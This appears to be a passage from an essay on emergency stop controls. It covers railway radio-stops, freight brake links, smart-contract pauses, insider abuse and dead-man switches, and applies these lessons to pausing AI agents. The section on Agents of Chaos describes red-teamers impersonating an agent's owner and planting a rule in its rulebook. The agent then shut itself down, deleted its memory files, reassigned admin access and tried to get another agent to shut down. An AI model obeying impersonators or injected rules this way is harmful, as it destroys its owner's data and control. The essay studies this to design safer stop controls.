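Polish railways have an emergency radio signal, the radio-stop, that makes nearby trains brake. The older analogue equipment can't distinguish a railway worker from a stranger with a transmitter. On the night of August 25, 2023, unauthorised signals delayed more than 20 services in north-west Poland, according to Notes from Poland (2023). Radio Gdańsk's *False emergency signals halt trains across Poland* (2023) put the weekend's total at nearly 100 trains stopped or delayed, in at least four regions. More false signals stopped 25 trains the following Tuesday. Police arrested several men, including a serving police officer.

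The company that runs the tracks, PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe (PLK), had known about the weakness. Its president, Ireneusz Merchel, said in a statement reported by Radio Kraków that misuse was fairly common and that the signal had prevented many dangerous incidents. He said false signals delayed passenger trains by under a minute to ten minutes or more, and never endangered anyone. Replacing the analogue radios would cost about 200 million zlotys, much of it paid by train operators, so PLK had planned to replace them gradually while it built a new digital radio network. After the August stops, it decided to speed this up.

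A rough calculation supports the original decision. Suppose 100 trains each carried 200 passengers, every passenger lost 15 minutes, and an hour of their time was worth 30 zlotys. The weekend would have cost passengers 150,000 zlotys, and the radios would cost more than 1,300 times as much. This leaves out freight and police time, but the gap is very large.

The calculation covers only nuisance, but a hostile government could use the same signal to hold up trains when it chose. The Polish authorities were evidently worried about more than delays. In February 2024 the infrastructure minister asked the defence minister for help detecting and preventing false signals, according to a letter to parliament from Ministerstwo Infrastruktury (2025), the infrastructure ministry.

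The letter also shows how long it takes to replace an open signal. PLK had started replacing 500 old radio sets with ones that could handle a harder-to-fake version of the signal, but it had not begun studying that version, and the train operators would have to accept it. The analogue system could be shut down only once the digital network was running, and the ministry could not give a date for that because PLK and its contractor were in mediation over the schedule. The network should eventually cover about 13,800 km of line. The company expected it to cover about 1,500 km by March 2026, according to PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026).

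Meanwhile, the authorities have to catch offenders one at a time. Poland's Internal Security Agency, the ABW, describes the arrest of a man who was trying to stop another train. Five services worked together to find him.

### The American end-of-train link

American freight trains carry a device on the last car that exchanges radio messages with the locomotive and can apply the brakes from the rear. *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (July 2025), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a weakness in this link (CVE-2025-1727). The link doesn't properly verify who sent a command, so an attacker within radio range could send false commands that stop the train suddenly or make its brakes fail. CISA knew of no case where this had happened.

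SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* says the industry had known about the weakness for 20 years. *CISA Issues CVE for Freight Train Braking Flaw*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, says that Neil Smith, one of the two researchers CISA credits, first reported it in 2012. The summary adds that the Association of American Railroads declined to patch the old system and planned to replace it by 2027.

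Several manufacturers build equipment to the same shared standard, so none of them can repair it alone. Siemens, one of the three CISA lists, told customers that no software fix was planned. The remedy is new equipment at both ends of the train, for which CISA's advisory doesn't give a price.

Delay is a much weaker argument for an open signal on American freight trains than on Polish railways. A Polish railway worker who sees a danger may need to stop trains whose drivers they have never met. On an American freight train, only the locomotive needs to command its rear device, and the two machines can verify each other without making anybody wait. If that took a twentieth of a second, then in the $10,000-a-minute example the check would save more money than it lost once about 0.5% of presses were spurious. The obstacle is the cost of the equipment, as it is with Poland's digital radios, which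 can encode the stop signal without giving the driver anything extra to do.

An attacker could also use an open channel to send a forged message that disables the brakes. That could kill people, whereas a forged stop may waste half an hour. A channel that strangers can use should therefore accept only a command to stop safely.

### An impostor accepted as the owner

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of OpenClaw agents. Each agent ran on its own rented machine and exchanged messages with people on Discord, a chat service. One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris.

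In the eighth case study, a researcher other than Chris repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash saw that the account's ID number, which stays the same when the display name changes, didn't match Chris's, and refused again.

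The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation and relied mainly on the name and tone to judge who was writing. It accepted the impostor and complied with a request to shut down. It also deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and conversation records, changed its own name and reassigned administrative access.

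This is evidence that the attack can work, but it doesn't show how often. *Agents of Chaos* reports that several researchers tried to pose as the owner and failed before one succeeded. The laboratory had also ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people communicate directly with an agent.

The underlying mistake was leaving the identity check to the model. The model's answer depended on the conversation, so opening a new one reset the answer. The program could instead compare the sender's ID number with the owner's before the model sees the message. This would take milliseconds and work the same way in every Discord channel. Shapira and colleagues suggest a weaker version, writing the owner's ID into the agent's instructions. They note that this approach is specific to Discord, and that an agent reachable through several services may have no single reliable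 ID to check.

Other researchers got similar results without impersonating anyone. One held Ash responsible for a real privacy mistake, and its replies became steadily more apologetic until it spent over an hour promising to leave the server. Chris reversed this with one message. Another added a "security test day" to a shared rulebook that Ash consulted, and Ash then emailed a second agent to try to get that agent to shut down. People can trigger an in-band stop through persuasion as well as forgery, and an identity check only addresses forgery.

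The shutdown was also the least damaging thing the impostor achieved. If Ash's program had let anyone halt it but required Chris's account for everything else, the attack would have caused a pause without destroying the files.

### Who holds the pause keys

The closest software parallel to an agent's stop button is the pause function in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold and move money without anyone approving each step. Only people with certain digital keys can trigger the pause. The blockchain verifies their signatures automatically, so the check takes very little time. Most of the delay comes from noticing a theft and getting enough keyholders to sign.

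*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) sorts the holders of emergency powers into fixed sets of keyholders, appointed councils, and a system's whole community acting by vote. Some keyholders can act alone, while others need k of the n keyholders to agree. Across 705 thefts and similar incidents, the time to contain the damage varied systematically with who held the power. A vote can be far too slow, as with the 48-hour delay on ordinary votes at MakerDAO. Compound, a lending system, gave emergency powers to a "pause guardian", which *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (2023) describes as four to six people chosen by the community. They can halt borrowing and a few other functions but can't shut down the whole system.

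Limiting powers in this way seems to sacrifice little. Elem and Talmon found that narrow interventions contained incidents about as well as broad ones and were slightly faster at the median. A narrow pause also interrupts less work, which lowers *F* and so weakens the case for a slow check.

Putting an average loss into the break-even formula can mislead, because the losses in their data follow a heavy-tailed distribution with an exponent of about 1.33. In a Pareto distribution, a standard model for such data, that exponent would put almost a third of all losses in the worst 1% of incidents. A check that suits the typical fault may therefore be far too slow for the most damaging one.

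A key also doesn't help someone who doesn't know about the theft. *SoK* (2022), a review of attacks on blockchain finance, found that 87 of 183 victims had an emergency pause, but concluded that slow detection limited its usefulness.

#### The pools that nobody could pause

Balancer runs an exchange where people trade against shared pools of tokens. Its designers worried about the keyholders as well as thieves. Under the original rule in Balancer's *Emergency Pause*, the second version of the exchange could be halted only in its first three months. After that, it became "unstoppable" even for the company that built it. Later pools typically had a six-month window.

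In 2023, a hack hit some pools that could no longer be paused. *Payload PR*, a proposal put to Balancer's community the following year, argued that a working pause on every affected pool would have prevented all the losses. It introduced a sixth generation of one type of pool, with a four-year window for pausing, and gave a small emergency group the power to pause them. Fifth-generation pools kept trading with their pause windows expired.

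On November 3, 2025, attackers exploited a rounding error that affected both generations of Balancer's pools. Rekt, a publication that covers such thefts, reports in *Balancer* that the security firm Hypernative, which already had permission to pause the newer pools, detected abnormal trades at 07:46 UTC. Its emergency controls triggered within 20 minutes, and a minute later every sixth-generation pool that could be paused was paused. Nobody could do the same for the fifth generation. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) puts the loss at more than $100 million across nine networks, and Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) quotes an estimate of about $128 million. According to ForkLog, Balancer's developers said the older pools took most of the damage.

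It isn't clear how much a pause on the older pools would have saved. Rekt reports that $128 million was lost in just over an hour, or roughly $2 million a minute. But the attacker collected the money in large withdrawals, and a theft that finishes in a single transaction leaves no time for anyone to sign a pause. A pause would more clearly have helped against copycats. The first copycat attack came 53 minutes after the original, about half an hour after the newer pools had stopped. BlockSec, another security firm, says the lack of a pause enabled such attacks. Rekt traced about $111 million to the main attacker and attributes the remaining $17 million to copycats and unreported losses.

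Others had no narrow stop and used much broader ones. An exchange on the Berachain network had copied Balancer's code, and two hours into the attack the network's operators halted the entire blockchain. They recovered $12.86 million, but the halt also stopped every other program on the network.

Once a pause key expires, nobody can use it, not even the people it was issued to. Balancer had a serious reason for making its pause power expire, since a permanent power to freeze an exchange is dangerous in the wrong hands. But it based the expiry date on the pool's age, even though the potential loss depended on how much money the pool held.

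### Presence and advance checks

Several designs try to provide most of the protection of an identity check without making the person wait. The simplest accepts physical presence as proof that someone may stop the machine. Anyone beside an escalator may press its stop button, but a prankster has to do so in view of other riders and can stop only that escalator. By contrast, someone who forges a radio signal can stop several trains while staying out of sight.

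An agent on a computer in somebody's home can have a physical button too. But many agents run in data centres their users never visit, and Summer Yue was away from her Mac mini when she needed to stop her agent. Getting to a button also takes time. An agent that does $10,000 of damage a minute would do $5,000 of damage while its user ran to the button for 30 seconds, which is more than it would do during the 20-second login.

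A company can also check identity beforehand, by having staff log in at the start of a shift so that the button on their screen works at once. If a press takes one second, the threshold in the running example falls from 65% to about 8%. A firm can be checked in advance too, as Hypernative was when it received permission to pause Balancer's newer pools. After the attack, Hypernative proposed extending that permission to the third version of the exchange.

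An advance check protects only against people who can't get a logged-in screen or a stolen key. It also can't admit a witness whom nobody thought to put on the list. If it still turns away 5% of genuine people, who then need five minutes to find help, the threshold goes back up to 60%. In this example, keeping the list complete matters far more than saving the last few seconds. A monitoring firm with standing permission to pause everything is also a tempting target, because anyone who breaks into it can pause everything too.

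### Short pauses that lapse

The brief hold that gives a second person time to agree can also give a company time to check who pressed the button. Anybody could then halt the agent, and it would resume unless an authorised person confirmed the pause.

If the $2,000 cost of a false stop comes from 20 minutes of idle time at $100 a minute, a two-minute hold costs $200. A spurious press costs the same on average under the 20-second login, which lets one in ten through. But a genuine press takes effect immediately under the hold, avoiding the $3,333 of damage that would occur during the login. The hold is therefore better as long as somebody reliably answers it. If an unanswered hold lets the harmful run continue for another five minutes, the hold loses its advantage when more than about 7% of genuine holds go unanswered.

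*Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens* (2021) implements a version of this for smart contracts. Any one of the trustees can freeze the contract, and the freeze ends automatically at a deadline. Freezing the contract still requires a trustee's key, so a version for AI agents would have to let strangers pause them too.

One attacker could keep the agent idle all day by pressing again whenever a two-minute hold lapses, which would cost its owner $6,000 an hour. A time limit alone doesn't prevent this. Under Balancer's four-year window, for example, an authorised caller can lift a pause and reimpose it in a single transaction, which restarts the clock. The 2021 design therefore also blocks a new freeze for some time after the old one ends. The developers of Linea, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, required both a time limit and a gap between pauses, because a malicious minority could otherwise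 block messages indefinitely.

But attackers can also exploit a waiting period. If 28 minutes must pass after each two-minute hold, the attacker can cause only two holds an hour, at a cost of $400. For the other 56 minutes, a stranger who sees real damage can't stop the agent. A thief could press the button, wait for the hold to end and then start stealing. However long the waiting period is, someone who presses the button at every opportunity can ensure that the agent is always either paused or impossible for strangers to pause. The waiting period should therefore apply only to people without credentials, so that authorised staff can always pause the agent.

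A system could also require the login only while more than 65% of presses are spurious. An attacker could deliberately trigger this requirement, but would gain only a 20-second delay.

A brief hold can do lasting harm if it comes close to a deadline. In a smart contract audit, CodeHawks (2026) noted that a pause blocked deposits but didn't extend the deposit deadline, so a long enough pause could use up the whole deposit period. Deadlines within the agent's own system can be extended to make up for a pause, but outside ones, such as the end of an auction, won't move.

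### Checks after the stop

Some systems grant access without first checking a person's claim, then review the case afterwards. Anyone who claims an emergency can halt the agent at once, but the system records who they said they were, and somebody asks them about it the next day. Like the penalties discussed earlier, the review doesn't delay the halt.

It also shares their weakness, since it deters only people who can be traced. A stranger with a throwaway account has nothing to lose, unlike the Polish police officer, whose career was at stake. People also tend to use the emergency route routinely if it is quicker than logging in. Elem and Talmon describe a similar drift in politics, where governments keep renewing temporary powers. Israel has renewed its state of emergency since 1948.

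Strict checks make more sense before restarting an agent than before stopping it. If idle time costs $100 a minute, a 20-second check before a restart costs $33, a hundredth of what it costs before a stop. Base, another blockchain network, separates the two permissions in its token standard so that more people can stop a token than can resume it. Balancer similarly intends for people to pause its central vault on suspicion, investigate, and unpause it if it was a false alarm.

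The objection to strict restarts is that they give more power to whoever can cause a stop. Balancer's 2024 proposal acknowledged that somebody might coerce its governing body into pausing pools and revoking everyone else's right to unpause them. Users could still withdraw their money, but trading would stay frozen until the pause expired.

Slow restarts also strengthen the case for checking before stopping. If the only person who can restart the agent is asleep and takes two hours to respond, a false stop costs $12,000 instead of $2,000. The 20-second check then saves money once about 24% of presses are spurious, compared with 65% before. A company that wants to leave its stop button open therefore needs somebody on duty who can restart the agent quickly.

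## Abuse by insiders

An identity check can't stop an employee who has the right to pause an agent and does it to cause trouble, because the employee's badge and password are valid. Since the check blocks none of these spurious presses, the threshold in the break-even formula rises to 100%, and the check never saves money, even if every press is malicious.

Insiders can also block a justified pause or restart an agent that somebody rightly halted. This is often worse than a needless pause. If idle time costs $100 a minute, a needless one-hour pause costs $6,000, but a fault that loses $10,000 a minute costs $600,000 if it is kept running for an hour.

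### Why an insider would do it

| Motive | Hypothetical example | What makes it less rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Spite | A dismissed clerk halts the payroll agent on the way out | Ending access at the moment of dismissal |
| Sabotage | A technician keeps halting a purchasing agent between payment and delivery | A wind-down that finishes the current step |
| Profit | An employee with a stake in a rival halts the pricing agent before a big sale | A fast restart |
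| Bargaining power | The only two people who can restart the agents threaten to halt them unless they get a raise | More people who can restart them |
| Concealment | A buyer who takes bribes pauses the agent that checks invoices | Checking the backlog after the pause |

The threat of dismissal can deter people who want to keep their jobs. It does not deter someone who has just lost their job, which is when spite is most likely, and it may not deter someone who expects a large enough profit.

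Concealment is probably the hardest motive to detect, because the pause can look like caution and can be short. If the invoice agent runs 40 hours a week, a one-hour pause is only 2.5% of its time, but a buyer who submits every false invoice during that hour avoids all its checks. The company can remove the benefit of pausing the agent by having it check everything that arrived during the pause.

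### Twitter, Texas Auto Center and Davis Lu

On November 2, 2017, Donald Trump's personal Twitter account disappeared for 11 minutes. According to Fortune's *A Twitter Employee ‘Inadvertently Deactivated’ Trump’s Account on Last Day at Work* (2017), Twitter first blamed human error, then said a customer-support employee had deactivated the account on their last day. BuzzFeed News' *This Is The Man Who Deactivated The President’s Twitter Account* reports that the person was a contractor who had been in the job about four months.

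Twitter attributed the deactivation to the worker within hours, presumably using its own records, and the account came back intact. It is less clear whether this was abuse, because Twitter said the account was "inadvertently" deactivated, but the timing suggests the worker did it deliberately, as a parting gesture.

A former senior Twitter employee told BuzzFeed News that hundreds of people could deactivate accounts with one click. Staff had discussed requiring "two keys" for prominent accounts, but Twitter never built this. If 300 people can use such a button and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of abusing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so within ten years is about 26%, compared with about 3% for 30 people.

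Texas Auto Center, a car dealership in Austin, took much longer to recover. It sold cars with a device that staff could use to stop a car from starting if the buyer fell behind on payments. In February 2010, customers began to report that their cars wouldn't start or that their horns wouldn't stop. *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010) reports that the sabotage affected more than 100 cars. Some owners missed work and lost pay, and several had to call tow trucks.

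Police arrested a 20-year-old former employee of the dealership and charged him with breach of computer security. *Disabling Cars by Remote Control* (Schneier, 2010) quotes a Wired report that the dealership had closed the suspect's account, but the intruder got in through a colleague's. The intruder first searched for particular customers, then found a list of all 1,100 customers with the device and worked through it alphabetically.

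The dealership at first suspected mechanical faults. The security writer Graham Cluley reports in *Remote hacker immobilises over 100 cars* that the disruption lasted five days. It ended only when the dealership reset its passwords, according to The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010). Police identified the suspect from access logs that recorded the internet address behind the logins, whereas the account name alone would have pointed to the wrong person.

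Davis Lu was a software developer at an Ohio company, which The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) names as Eaton, a power management firm. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network* reports that after a 2018 reorganisation reduced Lu's duties and access, Lu planted code that crashed servers and deleted colleagues' profile files. Lu also wrote a program that would lock everyone out if the company disabled Lu's account. Lu named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the company's list of user accounts.

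On September 9, 2019, the company put Lu on leave, and the program affected thousands of users worldwide. The department puts the losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars but does not say how long recovery took. According to PC Gamer's *Coder faces 10 years' jailtime for creating a 'kill switch'*, colleagues investigating the crashes found the malicious code running under Lu's user ID on a server that only Lu could reach. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025, and a judge imposed a four-year sentence that August, almost six years after the lockout.

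### The locked cockpit of Germanwings flight 9525

On March 24, 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 waited until he was alone in the cockpit, set the autopilot to descend and kept the door locked. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The people outside the cockpit couldn't get in to stop the descent, because the door was designed to keep attackers out and let the person inside block anyone from entering.

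Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The report by the BEA, France's air accident investigator, explains how the lock worked:

- Someone in the cabin could enter an ordinary code on a keypad. This sounded a buzzer in the cockpit, and the door stayed locked unless a pilot opened it.
- An emergency code sounded the buzzer for 15 seconds. If no pilot responded, the door unlocked for five seconds.
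- A pilot could move a switch to LOCK, which overrode either request and disabled the keypad for five minutes. Moving it to LOCK again restarted the five minutes.

The emergency code let the crew reach a pilot who had collapsed, because a collapsed pilot couldn't use the switch to keep them out. A conscious pilot could use the switch to keep out a hijacker who had forced the crew to reveal the code. But the system couldn't distinguish that pilot from one who was locking out the captain.

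The cockpit recorder picked up the first of five violent blows on the door at 9:39:30, and the aircraft hit the ground 96 seconds later. Using the LOCK setting once would have disabled the door's keypad for three times that long.

The BEA recommended no change to the locks. According to Euronews (2016), it argued that no system could prevent threats from both inside and outside the cockpit.

#### A second person in the cockpit

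Regulators could instead make sure that nobody was alone in the cockpit. When one pilot left, US rules already required another qualified crew member to lock the door and stay in the cockpit until the pilot returned. According to AIN (2015), an aviation news outlet, the chief executive of Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, said two days after the crash that the company saw no reason to change its policy. The next day Lufthansa adopted the American procedure, and the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines have two people in the cockpit at all times.

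The second person in the cockpit doesn't need to know how to fly. The door has a handle that opens it mechanically from inside, so a flight attendant could let the captain back in unless the remaining pilot prevented it.

But the rule also lets another person behind the locked door, who could be dangerous. Suppose an attendant in the cockpit would stop half of hostile pilots, and a hostile attendant would manage to crash the aircraft a tenth of the time. The rule then reduces the risk by 40% if attendants are as likely as pilots to be hostile, and not at all if they are five times as likely. The National reported that Germany's pilots' union thought the risks outweighed any improvement in security.

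European policy has changed twice since then. EASA (2016) surveyed the industry about how well the recommendation worked, and that July it let airlines assess the risks and decide for themselves. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that Australia's regulator chose the same approach, and the aviation news site 50skyshades reports that the airline SWISS dropped the rule. In a bulletin dated May 18, 2026, EASA (2026) went back to preferring two people in the cockpit at all times, this time because a pilot might become incapacitated while alone.

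At a company running AI agents, a lone administrator shouldn't be able to override a colleague's pause, because accepting a pause from the wrong person usually just wastes some time. If the administrator thinks the pause is mistaken, someone else can review it while the agent waits. Airlines face a harder choice. A pilot needs some way to refuse entry to the cockpit, because letting in the wrong person can kill everyone on board.

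### How often insiders misuse stop controls

Nobody appears to have counted how often insiders misuse the stop controls of AI systems. Perez's incident data record whether anyone stopped a system involved in some harm, so they are a poor guide to malicious halts of systems that were working properly. None of the cases above involved an AI agent.

The public cases are also a skewed sample. People notice when a president's account disappears or a hundred cars start blaring, and the people accused in these cases had lost a job, were leaving one or had seen their role shrink. An employee who pauses an auditing agent for an hour and then resumes it may never be noticed. Spite may therefore look more common than concealment only because it is easier to notice.

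A clean record at one company is weak evidence too. If 50 people can pause its agents and none has misused the control in two years, the true rate of misuse could still be 3% per person per year. At that rate, the company should expect one or two cases in a typical year, but it would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none in two years.

### Limiting what one insider can do

The most direct defence is to give each pause button a narrow scope. Someone who supervises the purchasing agent needs to be able to pause that agent, not every agent in the company. According to *Ex-Employee Wreaks Havoc on 100 Cars*, an article reposted by the forum user goose25 (2010), a single login at Texas Auto Center could control all 1,100 cars, and the company reduced the number of employees with access after the incident.

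Limits on repeated use help when an insider has to halt many things one at a time. If each login could have disabled only five cars a day, the Austin intruder could have disabled at most 25 cars in five days through that account. But a strict limit on pausing agents could block an honest employee who finds the same fault in 20 copies. Pauses beyond the limit should therefore still take effect immediately, but lapse after a few minutes unless a colleague confirms them.

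#### When people leave

Companies should end departing employees' access promptly because they may have little time to prevent damage. In February 2025, for example, a Washington software company that served more than 45 US government agencies dismissed twin brothers in an online meeting. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reports that the company cut off one brother's access during the call but missed the other's. The brother who still had access spent the next 56 minutes issuing commands, and the brothers' actions ultimately led to the deletion of about 96 government databases. The US housing department's inspector general says the deletions took several hours. In May 2026, a jury convicted one brother, Sohaib Akhter, of conspiracy to commit computer fraud and other charges.

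If the deletions were spread evenly over 56 minutes, the brothers destroyed a database every 35 seconds. Closing the missed account ten minutes into the attack would have saved about 79 of the 96 databases.

Closing a former employee's account may not be enough. The dealership in Austin had done that, but the intruder knew a colleague's password. A company also has to change any shared passwords and revoke any digital keys the former employee might have copied.

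In Lu's case, disabling the account set off the lockout. The company might have avoided this by leaving the account enabled but changing its password and ending its open sessions. Colleagues would then have had time to look for programs that depended on the account. But Lu could have written a program that watched for something else, such as a month without a login. The better protection is to prevent any employee from having sole control of a server, and to have a colleague review code before it runs.

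A planned departure is different because the employee may still be doing useful work. For the last week, the company could limit their pause button to a brief hold that needs a colleague's confirmation. This would still stop a harmful run, but a malicious press would do much less damage.

#### Restarting quickly

Trump's account was back after 11 minutes, while the trouble in Austin lasted five days. If idle time costs $100 a minute, an 11-minute halt costs $1,100 and a five-day halt costs $720,000. A quick restart also discourages some malicious pauses, because it reduces what an insider can gain through profit or bargaining.

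People can restart a system quickly only if they know somebody has halted it. The dealership lost time looking for mechanical faults, and a police spokeswoman said the owners didn't know what was happening to their cars. A paused agent should therefore display who paused it, when, and how to ask for a restart. A commenter on Schneier's post who had checked the manufacturer's website said the device in the cars had a 24-hour emergency override. If so, the stranded owners evidently didn't know about it or couldn't use it.

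Requiring two people to restart an agent protects against an insider who wants to reverse a justified pause, but also makes it easier for a small group to refuse a restart until they get something in return. If only three people can restart the agents, any two of them can prevent a restart by refusing. If ten people can, nine would have to refuse.

### Logs, reviews and honest mistakes

To trace a malicious pause, a company needs a log that records the account, the device, the network address and the time, along with every restart and every refused pause. The program should immediately copy each entry to a system that the people who can press the pause button can't change. The brothers in Washington destroyed logs, according to Information Age, and Lu deleted encrypted data on the day Lu's employer asked for the laptop back.

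The main objection to logging pauses is that honest employees, who already fear blame for halting work, may wait longer to act if they know someone will examine every pause.

A review that discourages pauses could easily cost more than the abuse. In the earlier example with $50 pauses, an observer makes 5,090 pauses in 100,000 runs, and 95 of those pauses are justified. If the prospect of a review discourages 5% of all pauses, the company suffers an extra $47,500 of harm and avoids about $12,700 of interrupted work, a net loss of nearly $35,000. To make up for that, the review would have to deter 32 malicious pauses of 11 minutes each, but only one if it lasted five days. Quick restarts keep malicious pauses short and therefore reduce the need for a review that frightens people.

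The 5% is a guess. A company could test it by staging harmless faults before and after it introduces reviews and counting how many people pause the agent each time.

#### What the reviewer should ask

The reviewer should ask whether the person had an honest reason to worry, given what was on the screen at the time, rather than whether the run was harmful, because most pauses in this example are false stops even when pressing was the right decision.

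Even that question will lead to false accusations. Suppose 10 of the 5,090 pauses are malicious, and a reviewer recognises 80% of them but also wrongly suspects 1% of the honest ones. The reviewer will flag 8 malicious pauses and about 51 honest ones. A single odd pause therefore justifies asking a question, but not starting disciplinary proceedings. A pattern is better evidence, such as an employee repeatedly pausing the invoice agent just before submitting invoices.

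#### What a no-blame rule should cover

A no-blame rule protects people who pause a system in good faith. The US offshore rules already protect workers from reprisal for stopping a dangerous job. For an AI agent, the protection should cover unnecessary pauses, even careless ones, because people can't be expected to investigate carefully while an agent is deleting files. People who are repeatedly careless should get training or a pause button with a narrower scope.

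The protection for people who pause a system should also cover ordinary mistakes that the pause brings to light. Otherwise, an employee who gave an agent the wrong instructions may let it run and hope that nobody notices. The protection shouldn't extend to theft or fraud, or a dishonest employee could pause the agent to gain immunity.

People who restart an agent in good faith need the same protection. If the company blames them for mistaken restarts but not for mistaken pauses, they will leave agents idle.

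The rule should exclude anyone who knowingly gives a false reason, uses another person's login, tampers with the log, or halts an agent for private gain. Someone outside the employee's chain of command should decide whether an exclusion applies, because the manager whose project stopped has an interest in finding fault.

A promise not to punish people may not be enough to get them to report a problem if they lose money anyway. The Germanwings co-pilot had suffered from depression, and the investigation examined why pilots might hide such problems. He had borrowed about €41,000 for his training, according to the BEA. Insurance would have paid him a lump sum of €58,799 if he had become permanently unfit to fly in his first five years of employment, and he had written that his medical history made it hard to get further cover. Nobody can say whether better cover would have changed what he did,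 but a pilot in that position has a strong financial reason to hide an illness.

Pausing an agent involves much less money, but a salesperson on commission who pauses a sales agent also loses income. The company should therefore make up the lost commission as well as promise not to blame anyone.

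## Dead-man switches and other controls that stop by default

A stop button does nothing if the person beside it is asleep, has gone home or doesn't want to be the one who halted the work. A dead-man switch reverses the arrangement by halting a system unless a person keeps confirming that it may run. Pausing then costs nothing, and continuing takes repeated effort. (Davis Lu's lockout program was a malicious version, with Lu's own user account as the confirmation.)

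Making a run stop by default hardly changes the incentives of somebody who is paying attention. The employee in the break-even example pauses a run only when the chance of harm reaches 24%. If confirming takes $1 of effort, letting the run lapse saves that effort, and the threshold falls to 23.8%. Confirming would have to take $100 of effort to lower the threshold to society's 4%. A dead-man switch may do more to reduce blame, since somebody who lets a confirmation lapse can say they were away.

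A dead-man switch is most useful when nobody is paying attention, because the agent stops if the next confirmation doesn't arrive on time. With only an ordinary stop button, the agent would keep running until somebody happened to look.

### From a held pedal to a timed button

The simplest railway dead-man switch requires the driver to keep holding a control in position. On Sydney's Tangara trains, the driver either held a foot pedal in its middle position or kept a handle twisted. Letting go of both, or pressing the pedal too hard, immediately cut the power and applied the emergency brakes.

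A vigilance device, which American railways call an alerter, instead requires the driver to act at intervals. If the driver doesn't, it shows a light, sounds an alarm and then brakes the train. Under the US rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the interval in seconds is 2,400 divided by the speed in miles per hour, give or take ten seconds. That is 96 seconds at 25 mph and 40 seconds at 60 mph, so the train covers about two-thirds of a mile between required actions at either speed. Below 20 mph, the interval is about two minutes.

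Moving the throttle, brake or horn handle also restarts the timer, so a busy driver rarely has to press the reset button. Before departure, the crew must let the timer run out and check that the brakes come on.

### The Waterfall accident

On January 31, 2003, a Tangara train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, with 47 passengers and two crew. The NSW Ministry of Transport's technical report, *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation*, found that the driver had very probably become incapacitated soon afterwards, with the train at full power. A separate Special Commission determined that the driver had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest, according to NSW State Archives' *Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Accident*. The train entered a curve at about 117 km/h, roughly 7 km/h above the speed at which it would overturn. It rolled over and hit a rock cutting, killing the driver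 and six passengers.

The dead-man pedal did not stop the train when the driver collapsed, probably because the weight of the driver's legs held it in place. The driver weighed about 118 kg. On the trains that investigators measured, setting the pedal took 84 to 96 newtons, but keeping it set took only about half as much. The investigators also put three police volunteers of the driver's build in a simulator and found that a person weighing over 110 kg could hold the pedal down without trying.

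The State Rail Authority, which ran the trains, had known about the problem for 14 years. In November 1988 an instructor had warned that "the weight of my legs will hold the deadman during motoring". The manufacturer first said it couldn't reproduce the problem, then conceded in 1991 that it was theoretically possible for a driver over 115 kg. Studies and letters followed, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had made the device safer. In the only maintenance check they could document, an engineer pressed the pedal until a light came on, which didn't test whether a collapsed driver would release it.

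Some drivers also defeated the pedal deliberately by wedging the stick of a signal flag between it and the desk. Investigators found matching wear marks in all 29 cars they sampled. Maintenance workers may have made some of the marks, and there was no evidence that the driver at Waterfall had ever used a stick. Drivers had complained that the controls caused injuries resembling repetitive strain, so the effort of keeping the train running evidently gave some of them a reason to cheat.

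A vigilance device requires the driver to press a button when a light comes on, which a leg or a stick holding down a pedal can't do. Several other types of train in the state already had these devices. A study for the Special Commission concluded that one would have prevented the accident by slowing the train in the roughly 70 seconds between full power and the curve. The NSW Ministry of Transport nevertheless warned against relying on vigilance devices alone, because a train can become dangerous in less time than their shortest cycle. A pedal that must be held down reacts immediately if it works, so the two devices cover different failures.

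### Confirmations that nobody made

A fresh action is useful only if a person performs it. At 2:28 a.m. on August 17, 2014, two Union Pacific freight trains collided at Hoxie, Arkansas, killing the two crew members of the southbound train. Both had fallen asleep, according to the US accident investigator, the NTSB, in its report *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains*.

The engineer had switched on an automatic horn that repeats the signal for road crossings, and it ran for just over four minutes. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015) describes tests on a locomotive of the same series, where every automatic blast restarted the alerter's timer. The trains collided 44 seconds after the horn stopped, nine seconds before the alarm was due. Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Issues Urgent Safety Recommendations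 to Ensure Alertness Devices Work as Intended* (2015) reports that the head of the investigating board said alerters had treated automated events "as if they had been human inputs".

The Federal Railroad Administration couldn't determine whether an alarm would have prevented the collision. Union Pacific modified the locomotives, and the regulator told other railroads to make sure only a direct action by the engineer could restart the timer.

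Requiring a train engineer to press a button may not be enough, because a dozing engineer can press it by reflex. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation R-99-53* (1999) recommended a "cognitive alerter system that cannot be reset by reflex action". The railroad regulator had earlier started research on the problem, but the contractor withdrew, citing the lack of a market.

### How often to ask

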